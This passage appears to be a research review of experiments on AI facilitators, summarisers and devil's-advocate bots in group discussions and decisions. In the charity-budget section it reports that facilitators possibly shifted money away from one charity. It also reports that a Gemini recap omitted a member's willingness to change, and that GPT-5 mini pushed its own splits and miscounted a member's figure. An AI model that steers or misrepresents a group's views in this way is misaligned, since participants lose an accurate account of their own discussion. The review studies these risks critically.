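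Without an AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on candidate A. With private assistants, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), as did 26 of 46 with the public facilitator. Groups with the public facilitator disclosed an average of 2.3 of the six privately held ratings of A, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups. Groups with private assistants disclosed 1.9, which was not a significant increase, but they repeated widely known facts about half as often as unaided groups, after adjustment for how much they talked and how many facts they covered. Both kinds of AI led to nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement with a choice.

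### How much of the gain is just agreement?

Córdova and colleagues count a group as correct only if all three members voted for A. A two-to-one vote for A therefore counts as a failure, although a committee that decides by majority would have hired the right person. Facilitation also made unanimous votes more common, so part of the gain could come from the third member going along with two who had already chosen A.

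Neither the paper nor its supplement reports majority choices, but the published figures allow a partial reconstruction. The odds of a unanimous vote were 4.11 times as high with private assistants as with no AI, and 4.75 times as high with the public facilitator. With 46 groups in each condition, only one set of whole numbers fits both ratios:

| Final vote | No AI | Private assistants | Public facilitator |
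|---|---|---|---|
| All three for A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three for B or all three for C | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Groups that agreed were right about as often with an AI (70% with private assistants, 68% with the public facilitator) as without one (65%). If the AI had only made agreement more common, and groups that agreed had still been right 65% of the time, about 24 or 25 groups in each AI condition would have been right, instead of 26. So more frequent agreement accounts for between 80% and 90% of the gain.

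How much of the difference between conditions would remain under majority choice depends on how the split groups voted, and the unaided condition had far more split groups. The next table shows the percentage of groups with a majority for A under different assumptions about how many split groups voted two to one for A.

| Split groups that voted two to one for A | No AI | Private assistants | Public facilitator |
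|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| One third | 49% | 63% | 62% |
| Half | 58% | 66% | 65% |
| Two thirds | 66% | 70% | 68% |

The gain falls from 24 points to about 13 if a third of the split groups had a majority for A, and to about 8 if half of them did. Some split groups probably had no majority, since the three members began with three different favourites, and this makes the highest shares less likely. The share could also differ between conditions, and the true gain might then lie outside the range in the table. Córdova and colleagues recorded every member's final vote, so they could settle this by counting the split groups that had a majority for A.

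Agreement still has some value here, since the AI does not seem to have pushed people into agreeing on just any candidate. With private assistants, 14 more groups were unanimous than in the unaided condition, and a net 11 more were both unanimous and right. If the 14 additional groups had agreed on a candidate at random, only about five would have picked A, the right candidate.

The supplement also gives a reason to doubt that better information sharing explains much of the result. For each group, Córdova and colleagues counted how many members could have worked out that A was the best candidate from their own sheet and the facts in the chat. Unaided groups voted unanimously for A 60% of the time when all three members could have worked it out, and 25% of the time when only one could. If groups with an AI had voted for A at the same rates as unaided groups with equally informed members, about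 15 of the groups with private assistants would have been right, no more than without an AI, and about 17 of those with the public facilitator. In fact, 26 were right in each condition. Some of these rates come from only a handful of groups, but they suggest that the AI mainly changed what groups did with their information. Córdova and colleagues make a similar suggestion about the private assistants.

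The final votes are also weak evidence of what members had come to believe, because each member received a $1.50 bonus only if the whole group voted for the right candidate. Someone who still preferred C after the discussion had nothing to gain by voting alone for C, since a split vote cost everyone the bonus. All three conditions had the same bonus, so it can't explain the AI's effect by itself, but the facilitator may have helped groups reach the unanimous vote that the bonus required. A similar AI may not produce agreement where people want different things. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), for example, an AI facilitator did not significantly improve consensus among people dividing money between charities.

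### Why did the two experiments get different results?

The difference between the experiments' results is probably not just chance. The rough confidence interval for the AI's effect is −23 to +6 points in the city experiment and +7 to +41 in the hiring experiment, with both AI versions combined. But the experiments differed in almost every way that might matter.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
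|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When the AI speaks | Every 90 seconds, and when tagged | When a score goes above 70 |
| Devil's advocate messages | No | Yes |
| List of who holds which facts | No | Yes, though a private assistant has only its own user's |
| Members' first preferences | All for the same wrong city | Three different candidates, one of them right |
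| Rule for the best option | Not stated | Most exceptional ratings |
| Pay | $3.75 | $2.80, plus $1.50 for a unanimous correct vote |
| What counts as correct | Most members report that the group chose the best city | All three members vote for the best candidate |

The members' first preferences are a likely explanation. When all five people like Myloria, a facilitator has to get enough facts into the chat and then persuade the whole group to abandon its favourite. In the hiring experiment, one of the three members already supported the right answer, and the other two disagreed with each other. Every group that overcame a hidden profile in Stasser and Titus's study also had a member who already supported the right answer. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that giving all three members the same wrong favourite would have made the task harder.

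The stated rule may matter just as much. Once A's four exceptional ratings are in the chat, anyone can count them, which leaves a member who prefers B without a good reply. This makes the task more like the card puzzle, where a correct argument tends to win, than like the choice of a student president. The prompt also asked the AI to count each candidate's exceptional ratings, so its summaries closely fitted the rule. GPT-4o's lists of pros and cons, by contrast, left groups to decide how much each point mattered, and five people who all liked Myloria could weigh the points in Myloria's favour.

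Dissent is also a plausible cause. Devil's advocate messages reached 56% of the people with private assistants and 76% of those with the public facilitator. These messages target early agreement, which was the most likely way for groups in the city experiment to go wrong. But every group with an AI in the hiring experiment could also receive summaries and nudges, and nearly everyone saw at least one summary, so the effect of one kind of message can't be separated from another's. Other experiments, discussed later in this report, test devil's advocates on their own.

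The evidence on timing is weaker. Some people in the city experiment complained that messages were repetitive and interrupted the conversation, and a facilitator that waits for a pause should cause less of this. However, Córdova and colleagues took the threshold of 70 from their own scoring guide and checked it on pilot conversations, and they ran no groups with a fixed schedule for comparison. The better model may also have helped, since deciding when to speak requires understanding the conversation well. But a weak model can't fully explain the city result, because human facilitators with the same instructions didn't improve decisions either, although they were ordinary participants rather than professionals.

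Group size and pay could have had effects in the same direction. Three people have fewer facts to learn from one another than five, and they can agree more easily. In the city experiment, nobody lost anything by making a wrong choice. Neither factor can explain a difference between groups with and without an AI in the same experiment, but either could change how much an AI helps.

Researchers could easily test several of these explanations. Alsobay and colleagues have released their data and their experiment's software, so another team could run the threshold-based facilitator on the city task, with devil's advocate messages in half the groups. If the facilitator failed even with those messages, the members' shared first preference or the missing rule would become the more likely cause. If it worked only with the messages, dissent would explain most of the improvement.

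### Should an AI prompt people in private?

Researchers tested automatic nudges before language models could follow a group chat well. Do, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, had 42 small groups write an advertising slogan for a bake sale. Every six minutes, a chatbot identified the member who had contributed least, based on how many messages and different words each person had written. Depending on the condition, it wrote to that person by name or to everyone, either in the open chat or privately. In a control condition, it only made a general remark about the value of balanced participation.

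The researchers measured balance with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person does everything. Discussions were least balanced when the quiet member was named in public, at 0.19. A private message to the same person gave 0.11, and a public message to the whole group did about as well, at 0.10. The problem was apparently being named in front of others. Twenty participants said this could make people feel embarrassed and withdraw. However, people found private messages easy to ignore.

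More balanced discussions didn't lead to better slogans. The control groups had the highest average rating, 3.57 out of 5 compared with about 3 in the other conditions, though the difference was not significant. With only seven groups per condition, the experiment could only have detected a large effect on quality.

Do and colleagues also tried privately asking a talkative member to bring the quiet one into the conversation. Participants found this less intrusive and less embarrassing than a public message from the chatbot, and some talkative members put the request in their own words, for example by asking Kathy, a quiet member, what her favourite was so far. Others ignored the request, and participation became no more balanced than with public naming. A chatbot that relies on a simple count can also pick the wrong person, such as someone who writes little but thinks carefully. *To Err is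 AI* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on such errors, recommends that a chatbot that often intervenes unnecessarily should repair the mistake in the conversation.

GPT-4o raised participation in the city experiment even though it often named people in front of the group, which seems to conflict with the slogan study. But the studies measured participation differently, and contributing one new fact in ten minutes is much easier than contributing equally for half an hour. Someone called on publicly may answer once and then go quiet again, as Do and colleagues suspected had happened in their groups. Participants in the city experiment were divided about being named. One said the AI had reminded them to start sharing, while another felt singled out.

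Feedback about effort can also backfire. Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested four automatic nudges on nearly 170 online teams, according to a summary by Carnegie Mellon University's Tepper School of Business. Showing everyone how much effort each member contributed reduced the total effort. A checklist for assigning and tracking work led to a weaker strategy, and a prompt to discuss how to divide the work had no effect. The fourth nudge, a prompt to discuss members' skills and how to use them, improved the teams' collective intelligence, meaning their ability to work together across tasks. It helped members learn what the others could offer, which people also need to know in a hidden profile task.

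The largest test of private nudges comes from Stanford University's platform for online deliberation, which runs video discussions without a human moderator. If someone goes three minutes without asking to speak, a message appears on their screen. It may ask whether they have something to share, or suggest an argument from the briefing material that the group has hardly discussed. The software skips some nudges at random, which creates a control group. Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, compared 27,899 nudges with 5,222 skipped ones. The person asked to speak within 30 seconds in 10.4% of cases with a nudge and 6.4% of cases where it was skipped.

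The increase is about 65% in relative terms, but the platform has to send about 25 nudges to get one extra request to speak. Some of those requests may have come a minute later without a nudge, and a 30-second window is too short to show this. GPT-4 rated the contributions that followed a nudge as no worse than those that followed a skipped nudge. The first nudge worked best, with a response rate of about 15%, and the effect had disappeared by the fourth.

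The platform's designers prefer to intervene as little as possible. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) explain in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that the platform never summarises the discussion or takes a position. Members speak in the order of a visible queue, and a time limit on each turn prevents monologues. These rules restrain talkative members without anyone having to tell quiet ones to speak up. They suit spoken discussion better than text chat, where nobody has to wait for a turn.

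The hiring experiment is the only one of these studies to compare private and public messages from a modern language model. Decisions were equally good, but people rated the public facilitator higher on all eight questions about it, and the difference was significant on seven. The largest gap was in how much they felt they were collaborating with it (d = 0.44). Some people with private assistants disliked that each member was getting different messages. That complaint applies to summaries and counterarguments at least as much as to reminders to speak. A designer could post summaries to the whole group and privately send reminders to speak, but none of these experiments tested that combination.

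## Can a neutral AI facilitator or summariser change what a group decides?

An AI could shift part of a committee's budget from one good cause to another without the committee ever noticing. This is harder to detect than influence in a hidden profile task, where the experimenter can count wrong answers to see whether a facilitator pushed groups the wrong way. Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind report signs of the budget-shifting kind of influence in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*.

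In one study, 879 people worked in groups of three to divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members considered three different charities. They split a budget privately, discussed it by text chat for five minutes, then split it privately again. Groups whose members' final splits were closer together had more say over where the money went, so everyone had a reason to agree.

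In the first experiment, 68 groups had a different AI model in each round: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini. All three models had the same one-sentence instruction to help the group explore its options and agree on an exact split. In the second experiment, 225 groups each had one round with no facilitator, one with a summariser and one with a "principles-based" facilitator, in random order. Both facilitators ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their instructions told them not to introduce ideas of their own. The summariser restated members' views and pointed out themes and tensions. The principles-based facilitator had a list of six common problems, such as uneven participation, and was supposed to speak only when it spotted one. The problem it identified most often was that the group had agreed too early or without giving reasons, and it usually responded by checking whether everyone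 really agreed.

### Measuring agreement

The main outcome was a consensus score based on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that researchers normally use to check whether several people code the same material alike:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared difference between two members' figures for the same charity. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two of the group's nine figures. One group, whose members used animal names, began its discussion with these percentages:

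| Member | Global Fund for Women | Clean Ocean Action | Rainforest Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Bear | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Pig | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Here Dₒ is about 111 and Dₑ is 337.5, so α is 0.67. Parisi and colleagues then rescaled α with the formula (300α + 100)/4. This group scores 75 out of 100, and identical splits would score 100.

The score can be the same for small and large disagreements. Three members who propose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 differ by a single percentage point but score 0, the same as three members who each give everything to a different charity. This is because alpha compares the disagreement about each charity with the overall variation in the figures, and in both cases the charities have equal averages, so all the variation is disagreement. The team also measured how far members' figures were spread out, and the differences between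 conditions were small on that measure too.

Scores rose by an average of 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the principles-based facilitator. Neither facilitator made a statistically significant difference. Parisi and colleagues describe the effects as consistently positive, but the average gain was smaller with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator.

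Groups had little room for improvement. Without a facilitator, the median score after discussion was 91 in the first round and 100 in the second and third, so at least half of these groups agreed exactly in the later rounds. Everyone had the same information about the charities, and few people had much reason to hold out. The result is weak evidence about groups with a serious conflict.

### Did the facilitators move money away from one charity?

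Final allocations to the Global Fund for Women were 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. The average charity received 33% of its round's budget, so a drop of 5.5 points is about a sixth of the average share. If every group had counted equally towards the payout, the two facilitators together would have cost the fund roughly $65.

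Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance and call it exploratory. It compared two facilitators across nine charities, making 18 comparisons. If the facilitators had no effect on any charity, about one of the 18 would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by chance. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0028. The reported p-value is below 0.001, so the finding is still statistically significant. It would be significant even if the team had also tested all three models from the first experiment on every charity, which would make 45 comparisons and a threshold of 0.0011.

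However, the p-value may be too low, because Parisi and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which assumes independent observations. Three people who have just talked one another into the same split are not independent. The paper doesn't state whether the test counted people or groups, but the figures suggest people. Each charity came up once per group, so about 75 groups discussed the fund in each condition. For a 3.8-point difference to reach p < 0.001 with so few groups, the standard deviation of the groups' average allocations to the fund would have to be at most about 7 points. With 225 people per condition, a standard deviation of 12 points among individual allocations would be low enough. In the published transcripts, one group settled on 20% for the fund and another started with all three members at 40% or more, so a standard deviation of 7 points between groups seems too low.

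If all the members of each group finished with the same split, a p-value of 0.001 based on people would become about 0.06 based on groups. For the result to stay significant after correcting for 18 comparisons as well, the original p-value would have to be around one in five million or lower. It was reported only as "below 0.001", so we can't tell whether it was that low.

The comparison also uses only final allocations, so it can't rule out that people in the rounds with a facilitator happened to like the fund less before the discussion. Everyone recorded an initial split, so Parisi and colleagues could check this by comparing how far members moved from it, with the group as the unit of analysis. Until someone does that, the shift is a reason to run another experiment, not an established effect. The paper's second example, an apparent increase in donations to an animal welfare charity with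 Gemini, is weaker still because it comes from the first experiment, which had no groups without a facilitator.

A real shift might not be steering either, if members' own reasons caused it. In one group with no facilitator, a member called the women's fund "too vague" and wanted to know what the money would pay for. A facilitator that asks people to justify their choices could bring out more doubts like this, and the fund would then get less money because members had thought harder about it.

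### How a recap might influence a decision

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators influenced groups by repeating members' proposals. A recap can turn one person's unusual figure into an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements towards it, and may also make the figure look like a serious option for the whole group.

A transcript from the first experiment shows how this could happen. Bear wanted to give 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Alligator had split everything between the animal charities, but added, "I can definitely change". In its recap, Gemini repeated Alligator's 50/50 split, pointed out that this split might leave the orphans with 0%, and omitted the offer to change. Nine seconds later, Bear offered to raise each animal charity to 50%. Gemini then asked whether everyone would accept 50/50/0, and all three had agreed within three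 minutes of the start.

The recap may not have changed the decision, since all three members preferred animals from the beginning. Gemini also asked twice whether anyone wanted to keep something for the orphans. But a human secretary who left out "I can definitely change" would have misled the group about how firm the proposal was.

The broader evidence for anchoring is mixed. The facilitators' shifts tended to be larger for charities on which unaided groups varied more. Parisi and colleagues take this as support for anchoring because those charities attract more extreme proposals. But chance differences between conditions are also larger when the figures vary more. The biggest shift came from the principles-based facilitator, which had no general instruction to recap. Anchoring also doesn't explain the direction of the shift, since repeating high proposals should help a charity as much as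 repeating low ones hurts it.

Some of the models did much more than recap. In one discussion, GPT-5 mini opened by proposing three splits of its own, and one member replied only "option b". It calculated running averages of the members' figures and asked people to accept them. Towards the end, a member, Swan, wrote "40-40-20" and then clarified that the 20 was for the rainforest charity. The next average still counted Swan's rainforest figure as 40, which moved about seven points from aid for Sudan to the rainforest. Time ran out four seconds later, before anyone could reply.

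A simple experiment could test for anchoring. The same AI would recap members' reasons in every group but repeat their figures in only half of the groups. If repeating the figures anchors members, the final splits in those groups should be closer to the proposals the AI repeated.

### Feeling included and taking part

When asked which rounds they preferred, participants in the second experiment chose facilitated ones significantly more often than unfacilitated ones. People who liked the summariser mostly praised its recaps, while those who liked the principles-based facilitator praised its questions. People who cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer having no facilitator (a correlation of −0.32).

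The preference for facilitated rounds may be weaker than it sounds, because two of the three rounds had a facilitator. If participants had chosen at random, 33% would have preferred the unfacilitated round. Parisi and colleagues counted 239 comments from people who preferred that round because their group already agreed. If each comment came from a different person, at least 35% of the 675 participants preferred it.

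A model's popularity was also a poor guide to how much consensus its groups gained. In the first experiment, participants liked Claude 4.5 Haiku least, but its groups gained the most consensus on average, 27.9 points compared with 17.3 for GPT-5 mini, though that difference could be due to chance.

Many people said that the facilitators had made the discussion more inclusive. Among the comments explaining a preference, 90 about the summariser and 106 about the principles-based facilitator mentioned this. The measurements don't match:

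| Per discussion | No facilitator | Summariser | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Variance in members' message counts | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Members wrote slightly less with a facilitator, and the summariser wrote more than the three members combined. Participation was no more equal. Members' answers to a direct question about feeling heard did not improve either, and praise for inclusiveness appeared only in the comments.

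Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", which is too strong for what they measured. Participation was fairly equal without any help, since a variance of 2.2 means that members typically sent about 1.5 messages more or fewer than the average of five. Message counts also leave out part of what people may mean by inclusion, such as being invited to speak. The principles-based facilitator invited quiet members to speak 251 times, and a member who declines an invitation has still been included in that sense. In the city experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, where members had separate facts to contribute, an AI did get more of them to add something new.

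The survey by Parisi and colleagues does not support their further warning that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI had the most influence. It had no question about trust in the process, and average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions. The safer conclusion is that people can like a facilitator and call it inclusive even when it hasn't changed who speaks or how much the group agrees. An organisation that chooses its facilitator by user ratings therefore won't learn whether it changes either.

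### What summaries leave out

Gemini's recap left out half a sentence from a three-person chat, but a summary of hundreds of opinions has to leave out nearly everything, and the omissions may not be random. To measure these omissions in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected opinions from 3,000 Americans on ten questions about topics such as tariffs, tipping and health insurance. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated an AI summary of other people's opinions, including how well it reflected their own view.

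Zhu and colleagues used these ratings to train a small model that predicts how well a summary represents any given opinion. They then had 18 language models write summaries and scored each summary against every opinion that had gone into it. The small model's predictions correlated moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48, while the best general-purpose language model they tried as a judge reached only about 0.20.

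Zhu and colleagues defined minority opinions in two ways. First, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives, and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Those who said yes had lower representation scores with every model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Second, they used software to find opinions with unusual content. Across all ten questions, these scored 0.036 lower on average. The gap was only 0.001 when the team picked opinions at random instead, so the difference in group size does not explain the result.

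Zhu and colleagues used a scale on which 0.125 equals one point on the original five-point rating. The average gap of 0.036 is therefore about 0.3 of a point, and the largest gap is about 0.6. The average gap is also half the difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models, so switching to a better model may help less than finding a way to keep unusual views.

In politics, a minority usually means the side with fewer supporters, but neither definition matches that. The software looked for unusual reasoning within each side of the tariff debate, and found, for example, someone who supported tariffs because they restart conversations about race. People who felt they were in the minority often held common views, such as being unsure about tariffs and wanting more data. Of the opinions picked out by at least one method, fewer than one in ten were picked out by both.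 A summary has to leave some things out, and a policymaker doesn't need to know that one participant uses AI to help ferment kombucha. The loss matters more when an unusual opinion contains a fact or objection that nobody else raised, as Piotr's warning about the roofing firm did, but an average score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of omission.

The scoring model may also add some error. It learned from ordinary people's ratings, which contain few examples of any unusual view, so it could underrate how well a summary covers one. Zhu and colleagues could check this by asking people with unusual views to rate the summaries.

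### Does it matter who comes first?

A summariser could also favour opinions because of their position in the input. Zhu and colleagues tested this by giving two models up to 1,000 opinions and comparing how well the summaries represented the opinions at each position. The scores went up and down without any consistent trend, although the paper's abstract lists position as a risk and its introduction says that summaries are sensitive to order.

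Other studies disagree about whether the order of the input affects whose views a summary favours. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes work by Olabisi and Agrawal, who sorted tweets by dialect and found that summaries could favour whichever group came first. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), summaries of parliamentary debates put those who spoke in the middle at a disadvantage. But *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports minimal position effects in summaries of political news by models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

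These results may be compatible. Whether order affects a summary probably depends on the model, the length of the text and how the opinions are arranged. A slight preference for early material does little harm when opinions arrive in random order, because every viewpoint has some early supporters, but when one side's contributions all come first, it benefits only that side. An organiser can prevent this in a written consultation by shuffling the responses. This is harder in a live discussion, because people reply to one another and the order is part of the meaning.

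The parliamentary study also tested ways to reduce the bias. Changing the prompt had no significant effect. Hierarchical summarising, in which the model summarises parts of the debate and then combines those summaries, reduced the bias with every model, and adding more layers reduced it further. This suggests that telling an AI to be fair to every speaker may achieve less than changing how it processes the debate.

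### Letting people check the summary

Another approach is to let people find and correct errors in a summary. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes storing, for each clause of a group statement, a list of the contributions that support it. Some of the evidence would come from "knockout tests", which remove a contribution to estimate how much it influenced the clause. Members could then look up whose comments a clause came from and where their own comments were used. Alligator, for example, could have seen that "I can definitely change" was not used in any clause.

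In BCause, a discussion platform described in *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026), software sorts a meeting's transcript into issues, positions and arguments, and one human curator reviews and edits the result before the discussion continues online. A curator can fix obvious mistakes, but only Swan knew for certain which charity was supposed to get the 20. Members can more easily spot errors about themselves, though in a five-minute chat they may not have time to read every recap, let alone dispute it.

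The best evidence for letting members correct an AI's summary is still the Habermas Machine's critique step, which moved its statements towards the minority's views. A live facilitator could copy this by asking "Did I get anyone wrong?" before a decision. A trial could add that question in half the groups, count the errors members corrected, and check whether the corrections changed the decision.

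Enríquez and colleagues consider preserving minority views an unsolved problem in using AI to summarise public opinion, and point out that those views are often scarce in models' training data too. Source links would not show people an opinion that the summary omitted, so they also need a list of the contributions it did not use.

### Borrowed words and borrowed attention

Even an accurate recap replaces members' words with the AI's. In one charity discussion, members talked about oceans, rainforests and "human beings", and the summariser described these as environmental benefits and human welfare. Badger, a member who had given the most to orphans and questioned why oceans matter to people, later agreed that "the environment is also very important". No member had used the word "environment" before. Badger might have said it anyway, but a broad label like this makes it easier to treat two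 separate charities as one cause.

*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) tested whether people pick up an AI's language. In the first experiment, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. Half used a version instructed to be warm, and half used a formal one. Each person then discussed the work face to face with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used.

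People doing the same task use many of the same words, so the researchers compared each person's speech with the words their own chatbot had used and with the words a chatbot had shown someone in the other condition. The average utterance contained 3.00 words from the person's own chatbot and 2.79 from the other person's. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02) but amounts to about one extra word in every five utterances.

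The second experiment is closer to group facilitation. Twenty teams of three or four spent 40 minutes on a puzzle while an "AI" assistant played recorded messages at fixed intervals. The messages were either helpful or unhelpful, in a human or a robotic voice. Teams used the assistant's names for the puzzle's main elements about 6 percentage points more often for elements it had just mentioned than for those it hadn't. The difference was about 15 points when the messages were helpful and in a human voice.

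When the assistant's messages were unhelpful, by contrast, teams adopted its words for minor things such as the gems but not its names for the main elements. Riedl and colleagues also report that the assistant affected members' shared understanding of the task and what they paid attention to together, which they measured by tracking when each topic came up. They argue that this influence doesn't depend on people trusting the AI, since most participants didn't consider the assistant very capable.

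The evidence for changes in vocabulary is better than the evidence for changes in attention or understanding. No team worked without an assistant, so the experiment can only compare different assistants, and each combination of voice and message had only five teams. For vocabulary, the researchers could compare a team's words before and after each message, which makes a small sample more informative. Neither experiment tested whether borrowed words change a decision. A facilitator could easily reduce the risk by quoting members' own words in its recaps, and an experiment could compare those recaps with paraphrased ones.

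## Does it help when an AI argues as a member of the group?

Unlike the facilitators in the charity experiment, who had instructions to keep their own ideas out of the discussion, an AI participant contributes ideas, sometimes as a devil's advocate. The hope that dissent will help goes back to Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s. Asch's participants often went along with a unanimous group that was plainly wrong, but did so much less when even one other person disagreed. An AI can provide that disagreement without social risk, because nobody can punish it afterwards. But people may not take an objection seriously if they know the objector has nothing at stake.

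### A bot that asks "Have you considered?"

In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested a bot that adds arguments a group hasn't mentioned. They first asked 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society across Europe about AI in healthcare, and turned the answers into a list of arguments. Groups of four or five people in the UK then discussed in a ten-minute text chat whether healthcare should use AI.

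After two, five and eight minutes, a bot called ArgumentBot used a language model to compare the chat with the list. It picked one of the missing arguments at random and posted it with a short explanation that the researchers had written in advance. One message began "Have you considered reliability?" and explained that AI doesn't have human limitations. ArgumentBot never asked anyone to respond, but its messages were still content interventions.

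The first experiment had 1,786 participants and compared groups without the bot to groups in which it appeared as "Alex" or "Alex (Moderator)". The second had 2,611 participants and added two labels that disclosed that the bot was an AI. The bot behaved identically under every name, except that the moderators' messages were highlighted in orange. Vuk and colleagues deleted the bot's messages from the transcripts and had GPT-4o count how many different arguments from the list each person mentioned. When two of the researchers checked 100 comments, they agreed with GPT-4o on 80%.

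The effects below are in standard deviations, compared with groups that had no bot.

| Name shown | Arguments per person, first experiment | Arguments per person, second experiment | Different arguments per group, second experiment (15.4 without the bot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | +0.16 | −0.01 | 16.2 |
| Alex (Moderator) | +0.33 | +0.23 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | not tested | +0.06 | 16.4 |
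| Alex (AI Moderator) | not tested | +0.15 | 16.6 |

The bot clearly widened the range of arguments when it appeared as a moderator. As an ordinary participant, it had a significant effect in the first experiment but not in the second. The moderator title may have given the bot's questions more authority, or people may have noticed its messages more because they were orange.

The bot gave each group three arguments, so a group that gained one or two could have done so by repeating some of the bot's. In one transcript, members went well beyond the bot's message. The bot pointed out that AI can spot rare symptoms. A member called Baldwin replied "exactly", added that AI has larger databases and suggested that it could do part of a nurse's job, which led another member to ask about unemployment among nurses. In another group, the bot raised the difficulty of fitting AI into existing health systems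 while people were talking about job losses, and the next speakers continued without responding to it. Vuk and colleagues acknowledge that people may have copied the bot's arguments or thought of new ones because of them. They could find out which was more common by leaving the bot's three arguments out of each group's count.

Members noticed more new arguments under every label, but they didn't think the discussion covered a wider range of viewpoints. In the second experiment, they also felt that people had less opportunity to contribute, whatever the bot's label. Ratings of how well the discussion represented people's views fell significantly, by 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations, under every label except plain "Alex". These drops are small, and the groups had only ten minutes to deal with three unrelated interruptions. Vuk and colleagues also point out that their list contained mainstream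 arguments, so people with fringe opinions may have felt that the bot represented everyone but them.

Vuk and colleagues report that the bot had no effect on how evenly people took part, but their measure could hardly have detected one. It divides each person's number of comments by their group's average. If four tenants write five comments each, all four score 1. If Ruth writes 17 and the others write one each, she scores 3.4 and they each score 0.2, but the average is still 1. The average scores will therefore be nearly the same in every condition, however lopsided the discussions are. Vuk and colleagues have the data to calculate the spread of scores within each group, which would show how evenly people took part.

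The published results cover arguments and impressions, but not whether anyone's opinion of AI in healthcare changed or how satisfied people were. The groups also had no decision to make. Such a bot can add only what is on its expert list. It could have told the four tenants that cheap quotes often leave out scaffolding, but it couldn't have told them about Piotr's experience with Northside, which no expert list would have included.

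### A devil's advocate for the junior member

A devil's advocate has to identify what the majority thinks and argue against it, whereas ArgumentBot added whatever was missing, whether or not it went against the group. Chiang and colleagues made an early attempt to use a language model as a devil's advocate in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). A separate AI model gave each group a recommendation, and the devil's advocate challenged either that recommendation or the majority's opinion. Chiang and colleagues found some evidence that challenging the recommendation helped groups judge when to rely on the model that made it.

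Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, studied groups in which the majority also had power. They put 48 Koreans into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus of 5,000 won, although everyone eventually received the same pay. Each group chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The seniors' briefing stressed stability, while the junior's stressed the need to prove themselves with an ambitious choice, so the junior was usually the only one who wanted the bolder option at the start.

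In one of the two tasks, GPT-4o joined the chat. About every eight messages, it summarised the emerging consensus, acknowledged the reasons for it and posted a gentle counterargument as a question. The software discarded drafts that were too similar to earlier ones.

Satisfaction rose among both seniors and juniors. The juniors' average rating of the decision went from 4.08 to 4.96 out of 7, and their rating of the process from 3.92 to 4.68. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished, did not rise significantly. One junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion", a relief that Asch's work would predict. But that feeling didn't amount to influence. A senior described the AI as a useful trigger at first but said they tended to ignore it as the discussion went on. Another participant thought that if the outcome would be the same, it was better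 to save the energy and decide without AI.

The AI in that experiment disagreed on its own initiative and might never mention the junior's actual objection. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, added a version that could raise it. The junior sent the AI a private message, which the AI rephrased and posted as its own view. Only the junior knew about this private channel. The AI also kept posting its own counterarguments, so that the seniors couldn't tell which ones came from a person. This was meant to hide the fact that any person disagreed, as well as who it was.

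| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Junior's views posted as the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (out of 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (out of 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (out of 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

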